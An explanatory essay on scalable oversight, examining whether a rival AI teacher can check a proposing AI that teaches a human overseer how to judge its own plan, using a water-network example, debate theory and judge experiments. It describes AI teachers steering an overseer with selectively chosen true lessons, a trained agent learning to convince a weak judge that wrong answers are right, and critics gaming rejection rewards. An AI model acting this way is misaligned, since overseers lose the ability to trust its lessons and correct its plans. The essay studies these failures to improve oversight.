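# Opposing AI teachers as a check on how an overseer is taught to judge a plan

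## The problem of an AI teacher with a stake in the verdict

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a common version of the problem, an AI draws up a plan and a person, the overseer, gives a verdict by approving or rejecting it. Sometimes the overseer must learn something new before she can judge the plan sensibly, and the AI that made it may be the best-informed teacher available. But that AI may also gain from her approval. One proposed safeguard is an opposing AI teacher, a second AI that is rewarded for exposing flaws and gives the overseer its own lessons before she decides.

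But two AI teachers with opposing slants won't necessarily teach an overseer to judge a plan well, and if they fail, the failure is easy to mistake for success.

### Why the overseer needs lessons

An overseer may have all the evidence and still misread it because she lacks a concept, meaning a distinction or pattern that changes how she reads evidence. This is worse than lacking evidence, which she can ask for.

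Suppose someone is reviewing a plan for a city's water pipes and has complete pressure logs. Closing a valve quickly sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, an effect engineers call water hammer, and repeated waves can crack old mains. If she has never heard of water hammer, she sees short spikes that look like sensor noise. More logs wouldn't help her recognize the danger, but once she learns about water hammer, a single page is enough to worry her.

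Textbooks describe water hammer, but a more capable AI might build a plan around some regularity that no human has named. The overseer could then check for every kind of failure she knows, find no sign of one, and approve a plan that fails in a way she doesn't know.

One answer is to have the AI teach the overseer. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the case for this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They argue that over a long conversation, a language model can work out what a user knows and where she is confused, and pitch its explanations just beyond what she could understand alone. They want people to learn superhuman concepts from machines this way, and as a step towards this they cite a study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

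Kim and colleagues' method relies on a cooperative model, and they concede that it may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully. The difficulty seems to go deeper, because a teacher has to understand the learner to tutor her well, and would need the same understanding to push her towards a particular verdict. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, and compare its explanations with what they see inside. That might catch a deceptive teacher, but it is laboratory work that the official who has to sign off a water plan will not be doing.

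*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an earlier research agenda, separately discusses a benefit and a risk that both apply to an AI that teaches people to assess its own plan. The benefit is that people could learn directly from superhuman programs. The risk is that wherever interests conflict, whoever sends a message has an incentive to deceive. The agenda also notes that nobody can evaluate a teacher until the student has learned. If the student's first test is the verdict on the plan, poor teaching would not be detected before that verdict is given.

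### A water network and its proposing teacher

Suppose an AI proposes a new scheme for controlling when pumps run and valves open in a city's water network. Engineers have tried it five times, failing the first two times and succeeding the last three. The overseer has the full record and must approve the scheme for live operation or reject it.

The proposing teacher is the AI that made the plan, or gains from its approval, and teaches the overseer how to assess it. In this case it teaches her the concept of a "calibration period", the time a new controller needs to adjust its settings to the pipes it runs, which puts early trials in a different regime from later ones. The overseer had counted three successes in five trials. She now sets the first two aside and counts three in three, although nobody has run another trial or altered the record.

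The lesson may well be true, since controllers do need calibrating and perhaps this one did. The problem is why the teacher chose it. A curriculum is the selection and order of the concepts and examples that a teacher presents. Curriculum steering means choosing a curriculum for its effect on the verdict rather than on the learner's accuracy, even though every lesson in it may be true.

In the water case, the teacher could steer the overseer without teaching her anything false. It could choose, from the many concepts relevant to the trials, the one that excuses the failures, and illustrate it with systems that had early problems and then ran well for years. It could teach that concept before showing her the trial record, so that she already has a label for the two failures when she sees them. And it could leave out the lesson on how to tell a real calibration period from a convenient one,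 for instance by asking whether the engineers fixed its length before the trials began.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, report that selecting and ordering true statements can lead AI agents to beliefs those statements do not support. They connect this with research on paltering, in which people mislead others by telling the truth.

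An AI teacher can steer the overseer without malice or scheming. If training rewards the teacher whenever the overseer approves, the lessons that tend to precede approval become more frequent, and the result is the same as if someone had designed them to persuade.

Developers could try to train the proposing teacher to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true, which can match the honest answers on every training question. Training on behaviour might still work most of the time, and the theorem does not cover methods that inspect the agent's internals. But honest answers would not be quite enough anyway,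 because a teacher can steer a curriculum without giving a dishonest answer.

Watching the lessons also does not reveal whether an AI teacher chose the curriculum most likely to lead the overseer to the correct verdict or the one most likely to win approval for the plan. If the plan is sound, these can be the same curriculum. They differ when the plan is flawed, but only someone who already knows about the flaw can see the difference. Over many plans, a teacher that steers the overseer would get a high share of the flawed ones approved.

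### The opposing teacher

The opposing teacher is a second AI that is rewarded for exposing flaws and teaches concepts that count against the plan. In the water case, it teaches "change of conditions", the idea that a system can work in one setting and fail in another. Live operation will differ from the trials. If the engineers ran all five trials on mild nights, for example, the overseer can learn little from three successes in a row about how the system will perform on a hot afternoon when people across the city are watering their gardens.

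The two concepts are compatible. The first two trials may have been calibration, and summer demand may be a different matter. So the overseer has to decide how much each concept should count for this plan, not which teacher is lying, and her record is still the same five trials.

A proposing teacher that steers has an incentive to leave out "change of conditions", and an overseer who has never met the idea can't ask about it. The hope is that the opposing teacher, which has an incentive to look for that omission, will bring it up. The arrangement borrows from debate, in which two AIs argue for rival answers before a judge. A related note, *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), proposes optimising AIs to manipulate people, observing the techniques they use, and learning to detect them, with debate among the possible methods. That scheme would teach people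 about manipulation, whereas an opposing teacher would teach them about the plan's subject, such as water networks.

But the opposing teacher can steer too. If it cares only about rejection, its lessons on a flawed plan may be just the lessons an honest teacher would give, and the harm falls on the sound plans. "Change of conditions" is a good example of how this could happen. No trial ever matches live operation exactly, so the concept counts against every plan anyone will ever propose. If the overseer learns only that conditions change, she has a reason to doubt everything. To tell plans apart she would have to learn which changes matter for a water network and how to check the trials for them. ("Calibration period" has the same weakness from the other side, since it will excuse the early failures of any plan at all.)

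### Better discrimination, blanket doubt and overload

Measuring the effect of a second teacher requires recording, over many plans, how often the overseer approves sound ones and how often it approves flawed ones. The figures below are invented for illustration. With only the proposing teacher, the overseer approves 90% of sound plans and 70% of flawed ones. After an opposing teacher joins, three results seem worth distinguishing.

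| | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | d' | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing teacher alone | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Better discrimination | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | −0.10 |
| Blanket doubt | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | +0.39 |
| Overload | 55% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.06 |

Discrimination is how well the overseer's verdicts separate sound plans from flawed ones. Blanket doubt means she approves fewer plans, sound and flawed alike, without getting better at telling them apart. Overload means she gets worse at telling them apart because there is more to learn than she can absorb. In the table, her verdicts under overload are close to chance.

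The measure d' (read "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an overseer who accepts or rejects work. In this setting, d' is how far apart flawed and sound work look to her, and a second quantity, the criterion, is where she draws the line between them.

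The formula assumes that each plan leaves the overseer with an impression of how good it is. These impressions are normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and flawed plans but a lower average for flawed ones. She approves any plan whose impression exceeds her threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition of d' as the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d' is zero, she cannot tell sound plans from flawed ones.

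Nobody can observe impressions directly, but approval rates are enough. Let z turn a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(90%) about 1.28. Then z of the approval rate for sound plans is the distance from her threshold up to the sound average, and z of the approval rate for flawed plans is the distance from the same threshold to the flawed average. When one subtracts them, the threshold cancels:

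d' = z(approval rate for sound plans) − z(approval rate for flawed plans)

With the proposing teacher alone, that gives 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. With better discrimination, it gives 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88. The last column of the table shows the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It equals minus one half of the sum of the two z values, and a higher number means a stricter overseer.

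Better discrimination and blanket doubt have almost the same effect on flawed plans. Approval falls from 70% to 20% under better discrimination and from 70% to 22% under blanket doubt, so anyone who tested the opposing teacher only on flawed plans would judge it a success in both cases. The difference shows up on sound plans, where the overseer still approves 85% under better discrimination but only 50% under blanket doubt. Blanket doubt also doesn't require a second teacher. A supervisor could produce it with much less effort by telling the overseer to be tougher, which would move her threshold and leave d' unchanged.

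Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two separate rates. If half of all plans are sound, blanket doubt raises the overseer's accuracy from 60% to 64%, which looks like modest progress. If four plans in five are sound, the same doubt lowers her accuracy from 78% to about 56%. In both cases, her ability to tell sound plans from unsound ones barely changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies of AI-assisted decisions, where accuracy and agreement with the AI can conceal a shift in how much evidence people demand.

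Language models have already shown something close to blanket doubt. Chen and colleagues had five models audit recommendations, some correct and some containing a planted error. They varied the attached account of the checking and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. Longer accounts made the models harsher, although every account argued in favour of the recommendation. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% when the account was most detailed. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced wrong rejections but did not eliminate them. Across all five models, error detection stayed at 99% or above, but it had almost no room to improve because the evidence of each error was always on display. Two frontier models barely reacted. Still, the study suggests one way a second curriculum could go wrong.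 With more claims to check, the overseer fails to confirm more of them, and she may treat "unconfirmed" as "wrong". People may or may not react as the models did.

Separating the two rates can also change how we interpret an experiment on people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. Each condition had 25 people, who judged eight problems each. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an explanation in its favour, some saw arguments for and against it, and some saw the model's raw reasoning. Another group, omitted from the table below, saw a summary of the reasoning. The acceptance rates come from the study, and the last column is calculated with the formula above.

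| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, but d', a measure of that ability, doesn't support this. Raw reasoning did at least as well, and even the one-sided argument beat the bare answer. People accepted roughly 65% of all answers with the one-sided argument or the raw reasoning, but 57.3% with the two-sided version, the same share as with the bare answer. Accepting fewer answers may be useful when wrong approvals are especially harmful. All these results are uncertain, because each percentage rests on only about a hundred judgments and has a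 standard error of roughly five points. The study also had no rival teachers, since one model wrote both sides, and nobody learned a concept they could apply to the next problem.

### Whether anyone has tested the proposal

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which two rival AI teachers instruct a human overseer who then approves or rejects a plan. Such a study could exist under another name, for example in research on education or persuasion. For now, predictions about what an opposing teacher would do have to rely on similar cases.

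The closest experiment with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a strong language model argued for rival statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the exchange, and about half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued one side, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. The difference is encouraging evidence that rivalry itself helps.

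The study is weaker evidence for rival teaching. The AIs were defending answers, and the judges had to pick one of two statements and could not reject both, so the study could not detect blanket doubt. In a part of the study closer to teaching, some judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim within the same topic, where a real lesson should help. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as transfer, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance.

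Two other designs each contain one of the missing pieces. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play a city manager who revises a forecast after advice from one or two sources, which can be two AIs in different roles. The AIs give her forecasts but don't teach her how to read the task card. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gives an assistant a hidden incentive, sometimes one that benefits the system's owner at the user's expense, and measures how much the user's beliefs change over the conversation. That assistant has a stake in what the user comes to believe, much as a proposing teacher would, but no second assistant opposes it.

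## How teaching rival concepts differs from debating one answer

The opposing teacher is adapted from debate, which three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 and others have since tested on hundreds of people. Some of those results might also apply to rival teaching, but debate's inventors wanted to spare the judge from having to learn things, and much of the case for debate depends on how little she has to learn.

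### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI agents with a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides who won. Her instructions can be as simple as picking the agent that "said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same.

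The debate game trains the agents. Once they play it well, a user can in principle skip the debate and accept the opening answer.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent can easily win by refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, asks whether it holds beyond easily fact-checked statements.

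They illustrate this with the board game Go. If AlphaZero proposes a move, a novice can't tell whether it is any good. But she can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends, when she only has to count the score. A full justification of the opening move would cover every possible continuation, which is far too much to read, but the two copies play out just one. Since both are strong and play to win, the second copy would probably refute a bad opening move during the game.

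Debates in words should narrow in the same way. In an example about choosing a holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. An agent that drops its line of argument and starts another has conceded. Irving and colleagues remark that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where "both sides learn from each other".

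Debate can save the judge an enormous amount of work. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. She states the total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

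In an idealised version, where the judge is a fast algorithm and both agents play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The 2018 argument assumed that the honest agent could carry out exponentially many steps of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest agent needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many.

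### The water network in both formats

Suppose two agents debate whether the city should put the new pumping scheme into live operation. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Bob points out that the scheme failed two of its five trials. Alice replies that both failures fell within the controller's calibration period. Bob says the engineers didn't mention calibration until after the second failure. Alice produces a work order, dated before the first trial, that sets aside two runs for calibration.

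The overseer reads the date on the document. If the document is genuine, Bob has lost the point he based his case on, so he loses the debate. She can approve the scheme without knowing how a controller calibrates.

Summer demand never came up. An ideal Bob would have raised it first if it were the stronger objection, so his silence about it is some evidence that it is weak, though a real Bob may just have chosen the wrong objection.

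One teacher spends an hour teaching the overseer about calibration, then the other spends an hour on change of conditions, both using examples from other cities. Neither teacher wins, and the overseer goes back to the trial record with two new things to look for. She might find the work order on her own, and she might notice that every trial took place in April. She might also have no idea how to weigh these against each other, and no one has narrowed the matter down for her.

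| | Debate | Rival teaching |
|---|---|---|
| What the sides contest | Whether the scheme is safe to run | How to read the trial record |
| The overseer's concepts | The ones she arrived with | Change during the lessons |
| How a side loses | Its claim proves false | Its concept proves unhelpful |
| Direction of the exchange | Narrows to a date on a work order | Adds things to look for |
| Effect on later plans | None that the design needs | She reads the next plan differently |

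The first two rows are easiest to see in Irving and colleagues' notation for a two-move debate. Alice wins if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question and H is the judge's procedure for ruling. The agents search for the best x and y while H stays fixed, whereas a teacher tries to change H.

They left H alone deliberately. In another of their examples, two agents dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to one inference. Both accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. Alice denies that this free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. OpenAI's later work kept the same aim. In *Writeup*,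 an account of research from the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get correct answers from experts without making the evaluators experts.

The functor example works because its last step is formal, and Irving and colleagues expect it to leave readers uneasy. They concede that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge can't understand, and that people constantly reason with concepts nobody knows how to formalise. They also suggest that it may be possible to teach people to be better judges. So rival teaching addresses a gap that the inventors of debate identified. The gap still seems to be open, since UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the things a safety argument from debate would need.

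A concept is much harder to discredit than a claim. Someone can check the claim "Both failures fell within the calibration period" against a document, but the concept "calibration period" is neither true nor false. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, but a teacher who finds one controller whose early failures had nothing to do with calibration has hardly shown that the concept is worthless. To show that, someone would have to compare overseers who use the concept with overseers who don't, over many plans whose outcomes are known, and a single exchange can't provide that comparison.

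The most serious difference seems to be that a teacher can pick a concept for its effect on the verdict without telling a lie. Debate relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell, which doesn't help the opponent when there is no lie to refute. Perhaps a bad concept is also easier to expose than to teach, but nobody appears to have shown this, and the comparison needed to test it sounds slow and expensive.

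Debate has the clearer advantage in narrowing what the overseer must judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debate "eventually zooms in on an easily-verifiable claim". In explaining the proposal, OpenAI hopes that the debaters will pick out the most relevant arguments, because the judge can reason about only a few at a time. This can fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument so tangled that the honest one has no short reply. Rival teachers leave the overseer to pick out what is relevant herself, and each extra lesson gives her more to sort through.

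Narrowing also has a drawback. Irving and colleagues point out that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. An agent can summarise all the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts simply add up, but they don't know whether it works in general. In the water case the parts don't add up, because how much three successes are worth depends on the weather during the trials, and how much the weather matters depends on how close the pumps were to their limits. An overseer who understands both relationships may do better than one who has only watched a debate about a single point.

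Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They say agents could draw on past debates, but that this doesn't change the best way to play because the game is zero-sum. Their reasoning depends on the judge starting every debate in the same state. A taught overseer brings earlier lessons to each new plan, and her teachers can plan with this in mind. A proposing teacher with ten more plans on the way could teach "calibration period" on a scheme where the concept plainly applies, so that the overseer later applies it to one where it doesn't. Good lessons also carry over, which is the main appeal of teaching her.

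### Turning a concept into a claim

This contrast is overstated, because debaters also introduce concepts all the time. Alice brought up calibration in the second statement of the water debate, and the overseer may never have heard of it. A formalist could add that lessons are just more statements, and that H already describes how this overseer would rule after hearing any statements, including lessons.

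The formalist is right about a single exchange. There, a debate can often handle a concept as well as it handles a date on a work order, because one can restate the concept as a claim.

Bob can attack the claim that "trials before calibration do not predict later ones". Suppose, with invented numbers, that he finds records of 80 similar controllers. Of the 40 that failed during calibration, 18 failed again in their first month of service. Of the 40 with no early failures, only 4 failed in the first month. Early trials would then predict later ones, and Alice's excuse would no longer hold. Restating the claim this way also forces Alice to say which controllers she means and how long calibration lasts, so she can't stretch it to fit any plan she likes.

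The same treatment improves the opposing side. "Conditions change" is an objection to any plan, while "Peak summer demand is higher than anything in the five trials, and the controller becomes unstable above that level" counts against this scheme but not others. An opposing teacher that has to make its concept this specific can't easily cast doubt on every plan. This seems like a good reason to require every lesson to end in a claim that the other side may dispute.

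When teaching is translated into a debate over one answer, the first thing lost is skill. An overseer who has watched Alice win the argument knows one more fact about controllers, but may still be unable to look at an unfamiliar log next month and tell a controller that is settling in from one that is failing. Teachers build that skill through examples and practice, which have no role in a debate.

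Debating each claim separately also fails to test the teacher's choice of what to include. Every claim in a curriculum can survive attack while the curriculum as a whole leans towards approval. The proposing teacher could open that choice to debate by asserting that the overseer needs no other concept to judge this plan, a claim that one counterexample would refute. Suppose Bob names "change of conditions" as the counterexample. The overseer can't tell whether it is one until she has learned the concept and seen whether it changes her verdict, so the debate becomes a lesson and has all the same problems.

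Both sides will also leave some concepts out, and the overseer won't find these by examining the claims they did make. Zero-sum reward gives one side or the other a reason to raise any concept that would shift the verdict on the current plan, but only if that side knows of the concept and has room for it. Two copies of one model will tend to have the same blind spots, and an agent that may pursue only one line of argument will leave out its second-best concept. Neither side has a reason to teach a concept that wouldn't affect this verdict but would help the overseer judge later plans.

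### Experiments with judges

Most experiments on debate share a basic design. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes earlier ones as comparing the judge's accuracy under debate with its accuracy under "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer chosen at random. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer is a fair stand-in for a proposing teacher with a flawed plan and no opponent.

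Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. They ran 448 sessions of debate, in which two AIs argued opposite sides, and 448 of consultancy, in which a single AI argued one side. The AIs cited sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these. Debate protected the mainstream group in particular, whose answers went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, against 22.9% of consultancies. For the sceptics, debate's advantage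 in final accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The human gains that Carro and colleagues found in 2026 point the same way, but their results were mixed when language models weaker than the debaters acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic before it read the debate. With a correct belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. With a mistaken one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so a balanced debate did not weaken the mistaken belief. If people respond the same way, a proposing teacher that goes first has a large advantage. They may not, since debate improved human accuracy overall in the same study, and the model's instructions were somewhat contradictory. It had to answer from the assigned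 belief but also revise that belief if the arguments were good enough.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. In the study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to work from the same facts, so they were offering rival interpretations. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). That may overstate the effect of an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one language model. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke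 first and 41% when it spoke second. With the order balanced, the average is about 52%, barely better than chance, though the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story found most suspicious.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when a critic is useful to a model judge. Each judge, a weaker model, saw a programming problem or logic puzzle with a stronger model's solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting them. Further rounds of rebuttal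 added nothing measurable. Five pairings aren't many, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

The judges' error rates are encouraging. In the three pairings that benefited, judges endorsed wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. They got better at telling right from wrong solutions, rather than more doubtful of all of them. But this critic was free to agree, and an AI rewarded only for exposing flaws would have little reason to do so.

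In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate for its original purpose, which is to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model was the only judge. When a single agent presented solutions, it gradually learned to convince the judge that wrong ones were right. Adding a critic delayed this considerably and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. They had to cap the length of the critiques because otherwise the critic won almost every time by being long-winded. The judge stayed frozen, so only the agents learned, whereas an opposing teacher is meant to teach the judge.

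Rivalry may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while the two stronger tiers of judges did about 3% worse.

The older results are uneven as well. The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, involved no human participants. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a simple classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. In 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to help people answer hard questions about short stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then found that debate did help with questions from the same collection. According to *Training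 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 study attributed the difference to longer debates and to judges who could ask questions but couldn't see the story. In 2024 another group found a similar benefit with AI debaters, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that judges became more accurate as those debaters got better at winning.

When the judge can't see the story, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the text. An overseer in the water case already has the whole trial record, so improvements that come from quoting hidden passages are weak evidence about whether a new concept would help her read that record.

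None of these studies measured what the judge had learned to do. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that one couldn't affect the next, but a study of teaching would need to measure that effect. Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues averaged almost nine debates each, but comparing accuracy before and after each debate can't show whether someone had become a better judge by the ninth.

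The inconclusive carry-over test by Carro and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns facts. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Knowing that supersonic airliners existed helps her answer, but it doesn't give her a new way to read evidence.

The detective stories happened to reveal something closer to a concept, the habit of focusing on physical evidence. Liu and colleagues invited people to explain their verdicts, and those whose explanations focused on this evidence had picked the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody had taught them the habit, and they may simply have been more careful readers. A researcher could test whether the habit itself helps by teaching it to half of the judges and then giving everyone new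 stories with no debaters.

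## What the opposing teacher should be rewarded for

An opposing teacher is "rewarded for exposing flaws", but a developer has to decide what counts as exposing a flaw, and training will make the AI better at whatever earns the reward. The developer could reward the teacher when the overseer rejects the plan, when someone later confirms a flaw the teacher pointed out, when the overseer does well on test cases that neither teacher chose, or when the plan improves.

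| Teacher gets paid for | What this encourages | How the teacher can game it | What the payer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the plan | Lessons that lower approval | Cast doubt on every plan | Only the verdict |
| A confirmed flaw | Objections that survive a check | Raise many trivial flaws, or win over the checker | Whether the flaw is real |
| The overseer's accuracy on outside cases | Concepts that work on many plans | Prepare her for the test and nothing else | How the test plans turned out |
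| An improved plan | Objections the planner can act on | Take credit for repairs the planner would have made anyway | Whether the new plan beats the old one |

### Paying for rejections

Rejection is the easiest thing to reward the opposing teacher for, and probably the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 1,000 plans are flawed, and that the teacher gets the overseer to reject 90% of the flawed plans and 40% of the sound ones. The overseer then rejects 90 flawed plans and 360 sound ones, so only 20% of the rejected plans are flawed.

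That result might be tolerable by itself. Only 10 of the 550 plans the overseer approves are flawed, and her d' is about 1.5, so she can tell sound plans from flawed ones fairly well. A city might accept the waste if a flawed plan could kill people.

But the teacher keeps training. It has only 10 flawed plans left to stop and 540 sound ones, and every rejection earns the same reward, so nearly all the reward it can still gain comes from stopping sound plans. A careful teacher that stopped the same 90 flawed plans but only 45 sound ones would earn 135 rewards instead of 450. Training would therefore favour the careless teacher, which in the water network would teach "change of conditions" in its vaguest form.

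The developer could penalize the teacher for each sound plan the overseer rejects, but would then have to know which plans were sound.

### Christiano's two teams

*Adversarial collaboration*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, is about a critic with this incentive. It has no byline, but Arbital lists it under "Paul Christiano's AI control blog", so the author is almost certainly Christiano, one of the inventors of debate.

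As a metaphor for controlling AI, he imagines an employer whose staff are much smarter than he is. If the employer wants a layout for a computer chip, he can test the proposals and pay for the best one. If he wants the staff to design an AI that will act on its own, he can't rely on tests, because an AI that served the staff's goals would behave well while he was watching. So he hires team A to propose an idea he'll think is good, and team B to convince him that it isn't.

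Christiano worries that team B may find this too easy, since a clever critic can always find some flaw in a plan. He doesn't think this is a big problem, and he suggests two remedies. Team A can answer the criticisms or change its plan over several rounds, and team B has to find *significant* flaws, so the employer eventually accepts a plan he knows is imperfect. Christiano also expects team B to try tricks, such as claiming that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain. The employer could then call a tie, where he doesn't use the plan or pay team B.

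The tie seems like the most useful of these ideas, because it lets the overseer be cautious without rewarding the teacher for making her cautious. Rebuttals help if the objection is specific. For example, if the opposing teacher says that the engineers never tried the pumps in hot weather, the proposing teacher can produce a trial from August. Rebuttals help less against a concept that applies to everything, and extra rounds did not measurably help the model judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. Somebody also has to judge significance, and an overseer who has only just heard of water hammer can't tell whether a given pressure spike is a nuisance or a danger.

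The Arbital essay also describes something close to an opposing teacher. In one variation, team A aims only for plans that look plausible. A better-equipped team C coaches the employer before he sees a plan, and is penalized if he accepts one that team B later overturns. This gives team C a reason to prepare him well, but the penalty as described applies only to accepted plans, so team C could avoid it by teaching him to reject everything. It would also need to be penalized when he rejects a sound plan.

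### Paying for confirmed flaws

Suppose the opposing teacher earns 1 when someone confirms a flaw it has raised, pays a penalty *c* when someone refutes it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the flaw is real with probability *p* and the checker makes no mistakes, then raising it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The teacher should therefore speak up only if it is more than 50% sure the flaw is real when *c* = 1, more than 80% sure when *c* = 4, and more than 20% sure when *c* = 1/4.

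Researchers already train language models on a version of this rule. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answering trivia questions gets 1 if a grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 for "I don't know". This creates the same incentive as *c* = 1, because answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Changing the size of the rewards also changes behaviour in the expected direction. When a critic of mathematics answers in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) had a larger incentive to call doubtful answers wrong, the answers it accepted were right more often, but it accepted fewer of the right ones. The effect reversed when the incentive favoured calling doubtful answers right.

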